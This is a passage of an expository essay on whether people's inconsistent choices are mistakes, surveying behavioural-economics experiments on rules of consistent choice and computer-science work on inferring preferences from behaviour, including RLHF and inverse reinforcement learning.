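Economists have mostly tested whether people endorse rules about which choices are consistent with each other, a narrower question than whether they endorse a way of life. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of hypothetical choices. The table shows an invented pair with the same structure and much smaller prizes. In each choice, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets.

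| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safer option | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| First choice: riskier option | $0 | $30 | $20 |
| Second choice: safer option | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Second choice: riskier option | $0 | $30 | $0 |

Many people take the certain $20 in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. But within each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so it is hard to see why they should affect your decision. If you ignore them, the two choices are identical. Savage's own theory required people to ignore them (the sure-thing principle), and he had just broken that rule. He thought again and changed his answer. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him: "I have corrected an error." Allais thought Savage's first answer was not an error, because certainty is worth something in itself.

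### Letting people revise the rule or the choice

To find out whether ordinary people would agree with Savage, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, on six rules of consistent choice. One was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that if you pick one option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the other two is no longer available. In their example, the three options were lotteries.

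| Lottery | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $10 | 20% |
| Grey | $6 | 40% |
| White | $7 | 20% |

Someone who picks black when all three are on offer, but grey when white is removed, has broken the rule. Almost nobody picks white because it is plainly worse than black, but it may make black look better by comparison.

Participants first saw each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule make a later choice for them, possibly for real money, or to make that choice themselves. People tend to dislike handing over their choices, so accepting a rule was some evidence that they agreed with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to check that participants weren't accepting whatever they were shown. The opposite of the rule above is that anyone who picks black from all three must take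 grey over black. Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each of the six rules, and between 5% and 15% accepted each opposite.

Participants then chose among lotteries that often lead people to break these rules. Accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

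In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| What participants did | Conflicts with a rule (468) | Conflicts with an opposite rule (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their lottery choices to fit | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
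| Something else | 3% | 11% |

People tended to change their choices to fit the sensible rules and to drop the silly ones. If they had been giving way to whatever rule was on the screen, the two columns would look alike. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of people's violations of rules they had accepted were mistakes by their own standards.

The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret, because some participants may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone the first time a rule came up and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a version where turning down a rule cost $1, so that people accepted more rules and faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

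The results also varied a lot between rules. Participants changed their lottery choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about irrelevant alternatives, but in only 29% of conflicts with first-order stochastic dominance, even though it was the most popular rule. Under that rule, you take a lottery if, for every amount of money, it gives you at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount as the other lottery does. Participants may have liked the rule but not seen how it applied to the lotteries in front of them.

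Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people had less encouraging results. It used only the independence rule, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. Under this rule, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. When their choices conflicted with the rule, people changed their lotteries 31% of the time, the same rate as when their choices conflicted with its opposite.

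People who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their lottery choices to fit the independence rule. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. This is hard to explain if people change their choices because they recognize an error. It makes more sense if some people use a rule to settle choices they were unsure about. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

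### What survived a second look

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. Some rules had come up in more lotteries than others, and some participants had faced many more conflicts, so those rules and participants had extra weight in the overall figures. After correcting for this as far as they could, they still found more revision in favour of the rules than of their opposites. But when they looked at each rule separately, the difference was clear for only two of the six, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity (which rules out preferences that go round in a circle).

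They conclude that people don't see violations of the other four rules as mistakes, but the data can't support that for every rule. One of the four is consistency, the rule that if you choose one lottery over another once, you should always do so. Participants changed their lottery choices in 79% of their conflicts with this rule. So few people had accepted the opposite rule that there were only seven conflicts with it for comparison. The conclusion is better supported for independence, because the online experiment was larger and also found no difference.

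In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Participants who had accepted and broken the irrelevant-alternatives rule corrected 21% of their violations on average by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect appeared again but was smaller than in the original laboratory experiment, where the same calculation gave 71% and 17%. The new participants were also far less selective about rules. Of these participants, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% must have accepted both, although the two contradict each other. A tester who had asked only about the first rule would have counted all 78% as endorsing it, including those who also accepted its opposite.

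### Hearing the case against your choice

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 students a pair of choices like Savage's, showed them an argument for whichever pattern of answers they hadn't given, and let them choose again. Violations of the sure-thing principle persisted. The sample was small and no money was at stake, so the result is only weak evidence that people stand by such choices on reflection.

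The economists Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse recently repeated the experiment with 147 students and real payments. Sixty students broke the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did afterwards, but 65 students had switched. After reading Savage's case, 32 of the 60 violators started to obey the principle, and after reading Allais's case, 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it started to break it. The violations also became less random. At first, students broke the principle in either direction about equally often. By the end, 50 of the 61 violators took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, the pattern Allais had defended.

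So reflection removed some apparent mistakes and also persuaded some people to do what Savage would call a mistake. Whether a choice survives reflection can depend partly on which argument the tester supplies. Each student read only one argument, so the results don't show that Allais was right. This is a mild everyday version of the manipulation objection, because a salesman could choose which argument people read, although here the students' first choices determined it.

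### Tidying up or changing one's mind

People may also revise their choices because they don't want to look inconsistent. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to guard against this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and described the same investments in several ways. For example, they might describe an investment as having a 50% chance of reaching a second stage, which then gives a 50% chance of a high income, or simply as having a 25% chance of a high income.

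When a student answered differently under two descriptions, the researchers showed both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They didn't state any general rule, and students could keep both answers or swap both. The researchers then repeated the procedure for the remaining conflicts, and 237 of the students repeated the whole process two to four weeks later. Among these students, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end.

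Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for pairs that conflicted. This shows that people don't change their answers merely because someone asks them to reconsider. But students may still have changed their answers to look consistent, since that would give them a reason to change only the ones that conflicted.

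Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence. Students' final answers matched across the sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their unrevised answers. Students who were only trying to be consistent could have revised their answers in a different way each time, so the higher match rate suggests that they were moving towards something stable, though not very far.

The students didn't give up every inconsistency either. Some chose differently at a later stage depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment to get there. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Giving up a sure income may change how a student feels about further risks, and the students who felt this way apparently saw no reason to change their choices.

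When the students revised a conflicting pair, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, but 38% of the time they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for consistency, arguing that thinking had helped these students understand their preferences. That may be true, but a student who takes the second answer literally is reporting that their preference changed, not that they discovered what they had wanted all along.

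### Why the experiments disagree

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in several ways and got nearly the opposite result. They suspected that offering absurd opposite rules had made the sensible ones look better, so they left the opposites out. They also called each rule a "choice assistant" and let participants revise everything, including choices that involved no conflict.

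Their lotteries gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, a single draw decided what both lotteries paid.

| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first stochastically dominates the second. However, anyone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. People who expect to regret that might reasonably take the second.

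In the main analysis of 237 students in Bonn, acceptance of the four rules tested ranged from about 40% to 83%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

The lower acceptance rates fit the suspicion about opposite rules but don't prove it, because the students and the descriptions of the rules were different too. The layout of the lotteries had a limited effect. Another 112 students saw the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer layout, which doesn't show what the other lottery would have paid. None of them broke dominance, since it was now easy to see which lottery was better. For the other three rules, most of the clear-cut violations were still intentional.

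Much more of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it, so people who had turned the rule down at the start could not show that they meant to break it. Herweg and colleagues recalculated their own results without the people who had turned the rule down.

| Rule | Intentional, counting everyone | Intentional, counting only those who first accepted the rule |
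|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Branch independence says that if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome in both with another shared one shouldn't change which lottery you prefer. Each share falls by about 30 percentage points. The right-hand column is more useful to an adviser whose client has already said that she wants to be consistent, while the left-hand column is more useful to a government that wants to correct everybody's choices.

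Even so, Herweg and colleagues use the label "intentional" broadly. It includes a student who turns down a rule, breaks it, and then changes nothing. That student may have rejected the rule after careful thought, or may not have understood the diagram. A student may also turn down a rule without disagreeing with it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out about their own experiment, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for them.

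The order of the questions probably matters too. Someone who accepts an abstract rule first hasn't yet seen what following it would make them give up, and by the time a conflict appears they have already committed themselves. Slovic and Tversky's students made a concrete choice first and then read an argument about it, so they had no earlier commitment to a rule. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders while keeping everything else the same.

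### A weekend of reflection

In these experiments, people reflected for an hour or two on choices between gambles. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think about public policy if they had time to learn about and discuss it. In September 2019, he and his colleagues brought a national random sample of about 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend event called America in One Room. The participants received a booklet with arguments for and against proposals on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in small moderated groups and questioned experts and politicians. A control group stayed at home and answered the same survey questions.

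Some opinions changed a lot. Before the weekend, roughly 80% of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live and work legally in the US, but afterwards only about 40% did. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. The control group changed much less, so the news that month can't explain shifts of this size.

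About a year later, Fishkin and his colleagues found that the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they then voted. Some effect of the weekend had lasted, but a vote depends on too many things to show whether a particular Republican still held her new view of immigration. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the booklet, the arguments, and spending a weekend with likeable people from the other party. Unlike a student looking at two conflicting lottery choices, these voters hadn't necessarily contradicted themselves. Their new opinions may be better informed, but the design doesn't show that the old ones were mistakes.

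### Designing a test

A tester first has to decide how much to explain. The method that explains least is to show people their earlier choices and let them revise. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman that did this with choices between risky options. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency with standard theory, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Because people see no rule or argument, they have less reason to guess what the experimenter wants. But when someone's answer changes, the tester can't tell whether the second answer is better considered or just different.

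Explaining a rule or an argument makes people's second answer better informed, but they may also defer to the explanation. Including opposite rules helps to measure how readily they defer, but may make the ordinary rules look good by contrast. A tester with enough participants could check for this by showing the opposite rules to only half of them. Slovic and Tversky's method would be less one-sided if everyone received the arguments on both sides, although one argument might still be better written than the other.

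The tester should also decide in advance how to count people who do nothing. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 79% of the conflicts they resolved, but in 47% of all conflicts. If leaving a conflict alone counts as standing by one's choice, people stood by their lotteries about half the time. Asking why they left it alone would help, since some may think the situations are different and others may just be tired.

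An adviser with a single client can't use control groups but can borrow some of these methods. Suppose Ana says that other people's doubts shouldn't decide her career, and also that she lost interest in nursing because of her father's doubts. The adviser could show her the two statements together and let her revise either, both or neither. The adviser could also ask her to reconsider a few statements that don't conflict, to see whether she changes her answers whenever someone questions them. Asking again a month later would show whether her answer lasts. If Ana leaves both statements as they are, the adviser should ask her why before deciding she has made a mistake.

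## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

An adviser can show Ana two conflicting statements and ask which one she wants to change. But a pension fund with a million members, or a website that selects what to show next, often has only a record of what people chose. Some of those choices will result from false beliefs, the wording of a form or resignation to having few options, and the record won't show which. Economists have mostly tried to decide which choices to trust, while computer scientists have built models of how people choose and used them to infer what people want from what they chose.

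### Trusting the choices that agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule under which one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The analyst can first set aside choices that are demonstrably mistakes.

Suppose a canteen manager has records of one customer's choices between yoghurt, fruit and jelly. The yoghurt is labelled "95% fat-free" on some days and "5% fat" on others.

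| Desserts on offer | Choice when the label says "95% fat-free" | Choice when the label says "5% fat" |
|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt and fruit | Yoghurt | Fruit |
| Yoghurt and jelly | Yoghurt | Yoghurt |
| Fruit and jelly | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Yoghurt | Fruit |

The customer never takes jelly when something else is available, so yoghurt and fruit are both unambiguously better than jelly. But the choice between yoghurt and fruit depends on the label, so the rule leaves it undecided. It would still be undecided if the canteen had used one of the labels nine days out of ten, because how often each choice is made doesn't affect the rule's result. The manager can safely stop selling jelly but can't tell from the records which of the other two to keep.

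Now suppose the manager discovers that the customer had been misreading "5% fat" as "50% fat". The choices in the right-hand column were therefore based on a mistake. If the manager excludes them, yoghurt is unambiguously better than fruit.

Bernheim later limited such mistakes to characterization failures, in a passage that Fumagalli quotes. In a characterization failure, the person's picture of the options conflicts with the information available to them and changes their choice. Ana makes this kind of mistake if she has the figures on maths grades and misreads them. If nobody showed her the figures, whether she is making this kind of mistake depends on whether information she could have looked up counts as available.

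The rule also requires us to separate the options from the circumstances of the choice. If we treated "yoghurt labelled 5% fat" as a different food from "yoghurt labelled 95% fat-free", the customer would never have contradicted himself, but we could learn nothing from his choices about yoghurt under any other label. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the choice for the person. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so colour is part of the option. The moment at which the person chooses is part of the circumstances, because it no longer applies when somebody else chooses.

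Bernheim and Rangel apply this to someone who plans one thing the day before and does another when the time comes. Some people would trust the plan, because temptation didn't affect it. Others would trust the later choice, because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think the choices can't settle which one to trust, so they keep both and accept that the ranking is undecided.

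An attraction of the rule is that it never produces a circular ranking, even when a person's choices are circular. If it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, the person could never choose any of them when all three were on offer, since each would be ranked below another available option. But people do choose something, so the rule can't produce such a ranking. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are on offer. The rule then ranks A above B and B above C but leaves A and C undecided, because the person has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices would leave at least as much undecided.

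However, the rule is only as reliable as the choices it keeps. If Ana turns down the nursing course no matter how the adviser words the offer, the rule will rank her present job unambiguously above training. Correcting a false belief could fix this, but not if she has lost interest because the course seemed out of reach. The rule detects disagreement between choices, so it can miss resignation, which can make a person's choices consistent.

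### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists want to work out which of two conflicting choices a person really prefers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular, judge people's decisions against something like the preferences people would have with full attention and complete self-control. On this view, the economist's job is to identify those preferences.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a strange picture of a human being, in which a perfectly rational agent knows what it wants but is surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists have studied the shell in detail, but they have no psychological account of the agent inside and take its rationality for granted.

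An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen illustrates the objection. They let workers choose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Today's hunger seems irrelevant to next week's snack, so something seems wrong with these choices. But that doesn't tell us which snack a worker should have, since always choosing the apple would be just as consistent as always choosing the Mars bar.

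The same problem arises with prices. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Being told that you own a mug doesn't seem a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. Infante and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

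They accept that some cases are easier. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, we can assume that customers want to pay less, and call it a mistake when they pick a more expensive tariff. But this works because we can rank the tariffs from best to worst by price alone, without knowing the customer's tastes, which we can't do with apples and Mars bars.

Fumagalli replies that nobody has to believe in an inner agent, because his standards for an informed preference don't depend on what mental process produced it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* makes a similar point by distinguishing procedural rationality (roughly, how people reason) from structural rationality (roughly, whether their attitudes fit together). An economist can ask whether someone's preferences fit together without supposing that there is a flawless reasoner inside them. Fumagalli adds that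 Bernheim, for example, explicitly says that people often put together what they care about only when they have to choose.

This seems a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't settle the question of the worker's snack. Fumagalli argues that consistent and well-informed preferences tend to serve people better than inconsistent and ill-informed ones. Even if that is true, it doesn't help us choose between two preferences that are equally consistent and well informed.

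His better reply is that economists can often narrow the range. Suppose someone values the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. In either role she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $10 to the mug, so only amounts between her two valuations are in doubt. That is enough for many decisions. Fumagalli thinks people's inconsistencies are rarely so widespread that economists can learn nothing about what they want, although he notes Bernheim's concession that the approach may not settle much when inconsistencies are that widespread.

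Both sides are right about different cases. Economists can recover a range of preferences from a person's choices without imagining an inner agent, but when the choices don't narrow that range to a single preference, they don't justify calling one end of it the person's true preference. Sugden would rather avoid the problem and judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

### Running a model of choice backwards

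Computer scientists usually start with an explicit model of how people's wants lead to their choices. They give each option a reward, a number for how much the person wants it, and look for the rewards that best explain what the person did. When the behaviour is a series of actions, such as driving a car, they call this inverse reinforcement learning.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, explain the standard model for choices between two options. The chance that a person picks A over B is

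1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B))).

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. If A is worth 1 more than B, someone with a β of 0 picks A half the time, someone with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time.

Companies use this model to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a program finds the rewards that would make their comparisons most likely, and the chatbot learns to give answers with high rewards.

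The model allows only for random errors, which matter less as more comparisons come in. Suppose answer A is better, but three-quarters of people prefer B because it sounds more confident. With β set to 1, the program will estimate that B is worth about 1.1 more than A. If another million people split the same way, the estimate will stay the same and its margin of error will shrink.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) infers preferences using a model that allows for some systematic errors. For example, someone sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If a model assumes that people don't make such errors, her choice can only mean that she wanted a doughnut all along. The 2016 model also allows for the possibility that she preferred the café but gave in to temptation at the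 door, without having foreseen that she would. If she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, she may have foreseen the temptation. The model also allows for false beliefs, so walking past a noodle bar need not mean that she dislikes noodles, because she may wrongly think it is closed.

Their program calculates how a person would behave under many combinations of wants, beliefs and weaknesses, then gives more weight to the combinations that fit what the person did. The researchers also asked people to explain similar behaviour. Like the program, the participants inferred errors such as false beliefs and took them into account when judging what someone wanted.

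Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, modelled the mental shortcuts people use when deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people treat a patient's number of dependants as "none" or "some". Others count how many features favour each patient and ignore how large the differences are. Their models learn such rules from each person's decisions and predict those decisions at least as accurately as earlier models. But knowing someone's rule doesn't show whether it is an error. Someone who treats one child and four children alike may be saving effort, or may think the number shouldn't matter.

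### Two explanations of Ana's refusal

Suppose a program is given the information that Ana values her present job at 40 and failing the course at 0, and that she turned down the course. If it assumes that she knows her true 70% chance of qualifying, it will infer that she values qualifying at less than about 57. If it allows for false beliefs, there are at least two explanations: she may value qualifying at less than 57, or she may value it more but underestimate her chance.

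| Chance Ana believes she has | Worth of qualifying | Worth of training in her eyes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | She refuses |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | She refuses |

Any chance and value that multiply to less than 40 would fit her choice equally well. The difference matters because telling her the true figure would change her mind in the first case, but in the second she already knows it.

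The simplest way to tell the explanations apart is to ask Ana what chance she thinks she has. If she says 20%, the second explanation is wrong. That answer wouldn't confirm the value of 100, since at 20% she would refuse for any value below 200, but it would show that her refusal is very weak evidence that she dislikes nursing.

A program that couldn't ask her what she thinks her chance of qualifying is could still work it out from how she responds to different offers. Suppose one college offers a bursary that she keeps whether or not she qualifies, and another offers a bonus that she gets only if she qualifies. If she thinks her chance is 20% and values qualifying at 100, a bursary worth 20 to her would make training as attractive as her job, but a bonus would have to be worth 100. If she thinks her chance is 70% and values qualifying at 50, the bursary would have to be worth 5 and the bonus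 about 7. In each case, dividing the bursary by the bonus gives the chance she believes she has.

So observing more behaviour can sometimes separate a belief from a value. But this calculation assumes that Ana multiplies the chance of each outcome by its value. If she dislikes gambling, she will want a larger bonus, and the program will wrongly infer that she is pessimistic. To avoid this error, the program needs a further assumption about how she chooses.

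### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a goal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this problem is completely general. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, they split any explanation of behaviour into a goal and a way of choosing, which turns the goal into actions. The true explanation of Ana's behaviour combines what she actually cares about with how she actually thinks, errors included. But suppose we had a complete record of what she would do in every possible situation. These explanations would fit it perfectly too:

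| Goal | Way of choosing |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what Ana does | Always pick the best option |
| To avoid doing what Ana does | Always pick the worst option |
| Anything at all, such as collecting stamps | Ignore the goal and do what Ana does |

All three predict every action in the record, so no further observation of Ana's behaviour could count against any of them. Yet they differ completely on what she wants. The first implies that she never makes a mistake, while under the second every action she takes is a mistake.

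These explanations look silly, and scientists usually avoid silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring simplicity doesn't rule these out. We can measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the shortest program that reproduces Ana's behaviour has 1,000 lines. We can write any of the explanations in the table by adding a few lines to that program, so each has about 1,010.

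The true explanation can't be much shorter. If we had it, we could reproduce Ana's behaviour by applying her way of choosing to her goal, which takes only a few more lines. A true explanation of 800 lines would therefore give us a program for her behaviour of about 810 lines, but we said the shortest has 1,000. The true explanation could easily be much longer than 1,000 lines, because it also contains the information about which of her actions are mistakes. So a preference for simplicity favours the true explanation by a few lines at most, and may well count against it.

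Even a short true explanation of Ana's behaviour would have an alternative of almost the same length that fits equally well. We could reverse all her values and suppose that she pursues the opposite of what she values. The two reversals cancel out, so the predicted behaviour stays the same, and they add only a couple of lines to the explanation.

Ana may still have real values, and we may be able to learn them, but to do so we need some assumption about what counts as a mistake, and we can't get that assumption from her behaviour. A modest one is often enough, such as that people usually pursue what they want rather than avoid it, or that they would rather pay less for the same electricity. We make such assumptions about each other without noticing. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State.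 We suppose that she likes small classes, and it doesn't occur to us that she might like universities near the start of the alphabet.

If we ask Ana what chance she thinks she has, we also have to assume that her answer reflects what she believes. Strictly speaking, her answer is just more behaviour, and it could have nothing to do with her beliefs. An adviser can ignore that possibility, but a programmer has to decide how much weight a system should give to what people say.

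### Testing for bias by changing the results

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a narrower version of the problem, in which the observer already knows what kind of bias to look for. Their simulated users repeatedly choose between options with unknown probabilities of success and learn from the results. Some users are biased and see some failures as successes, or some successes as failures. The observer sees only which options each user picks.

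They prove that watching someone's choices cannot reveal a bias that works the same way every time. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a biased customer remembers every good meal correctly but remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. She will think that 70% of her meals there are good. An unbiased customer of a restaurant that really is good 70% of the time will reach the same estimate and go back just as often, so no number of visits would show an observer which customer is biased.

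The simulations gave the same result. The researchers trained standard classifiers on 10,000 histories of each kind, up to 800 choices long, and the classifiers were correct 50% of the time. An observer who could also see the real results did learn which kind of user it was.

The researchers then let the observer interfere by forcing an option to fail. They tried this on users with confirmation bias, who are more likely to see a failure as a success the surer they are that the option is good. An unbiased user soon gives up on an option that keeps failing, but a user with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. When the observer could also make users stick with the option, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely. When it had to wait for users to choose the option, it needed 27 rounds but caused unbiased users fewer failures (9.6 on average, compared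 with 16.1).

These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer only had to choose between two explanations that the researchers supplied. A real person might go back to a bad restaurant out of habit, or because she likes the owner, and the test would classify her as biased. The test can also miss a bias that doesn't depend on what the user already believes. If a user sees every failure correctly but overlooks some successes, forcing more failures won't reveal the bias.

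Biechy and colleagues have no human data and admit that 16 failures in a row would drive most people away. They say developers should never fabricate results, and that studies with people should use consenting participants, low stakes and real evidence. Asking Ana what she believes would be kinder and quicker than sending her a series of fake rejection letters to see whether she keeps applying.

### Giving doubtful feedback less weight

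Horter and colleagues tried to correct bias in RLHF without asking people anything further. Ordinary training uses the same β for every comparison, which treats them all as equally reliable. In their method, a second language model estimates how likely it is that the person's choice in each comparison reflects a cognitive bias. The higher the estimate, the lower the β and the less that comparison affects the rewards.

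One of their examples is a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method would give little weight to someone who chose the impossible answer, but full weight to someone who got it right.

To test the method, the researchers used about 29,000 questions designed to reveal biases. They simulated human feedback by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a small language model on this feedback.

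| Training | Correct answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Equal weight for every comparison | 1.8% |
| Less weight for comparisons that looked biased | 67.6% |

With equal weights, the model learned to give the biased answer nearly every time, because most of the feedback favoured it. Lowering β for all the comparisons didn't help, since that discounts good and bad feedback alike. When the simulated feedback was biased only half the time, the new method gave 82.7% correct answers, compared with 47.9% for equal weights.

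The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises bias. Compared with equal weights, it raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

This is good evidence that a system can learn from bad feedback if the bad feedback is identified for it. But every question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct, so the judge was checking feedback against a known standard. There is no such standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar, and a judge that marked down every vote for the Mars bar would be applying its own standard of healthy eating instead of the worker's. The judge supplies the assumption about mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide, and the people giving feedback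 may find it hard to learn what that assumption is. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

### Letting people correct the inference

Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people a program's inferences about their preferences and let people correct them. They had a language model suggest reasons why someone might choose each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and suspense for films. In one experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. Some participants saw only the options. After each choice, the rest also saw what the program had inferred about them on three dimensions. One group could keep or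 remove each inference, while another could adjust the inferred strength of each preference.

Even without any corrections, the program predicted people's other choices better with the ten dimensions than with ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This supports the idea that sensible assumptions about people's reasons help when those reasons can't be determined from choices alone.

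Corrections improved the predictions further, but not always:

| Kind of correction | Gain for dilemmas | Gain for films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (no clear effect) |
| Change its strength | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

Members of the film group that could only keep or remove inferences preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections. They also rated its predictions as more accurate, even though the corrections hadn't made it any better at predicting their choices. They may simply have liked a summary they had helped to write. But the researchers measured accuracy by further choices between films. If those choices were a poor guide to what people wanted, the corrections could have made the summary truer without improving its predictions. Someone may sincerely want to watch more serious films, for example, and keep picking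 comedies. We can't tell from the experiment whether her summary was flattering or her choices were a poor guide to what she wanted, and collecting more data wouldn't settle which to trust.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies typically rank posts by how likely the user is to engage with them by clicking, liking, replying or sharing. This treats engagement as evidence of what people want, although people also reply to posts that annoy them.

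Smitha Milli and her colleagues tested this on Twitter in 2023, and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of several hundred users, they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked and the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

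The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged posts, and more posts hostile to the other political side, than the list of latest posts did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. So, at least for politics, an algorithm designed to follow people's behaviour matched their stated preferences no better than listing the latest posts without trying to work out what they wanted.

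The comparison is informative because the same people supplied both kinds of evidence about the same sort of posts, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are right and the clicks are wrong. People may tell researchers that they want calm and thoughtful posts because that sounds better, and rating a post takes a moment's thought that most people don't give to posts they scroll past. When the researchers explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted, the result contained less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer posts from the other side. Some users might regret that effect of their stated preferences, though others might consider it an improvement.

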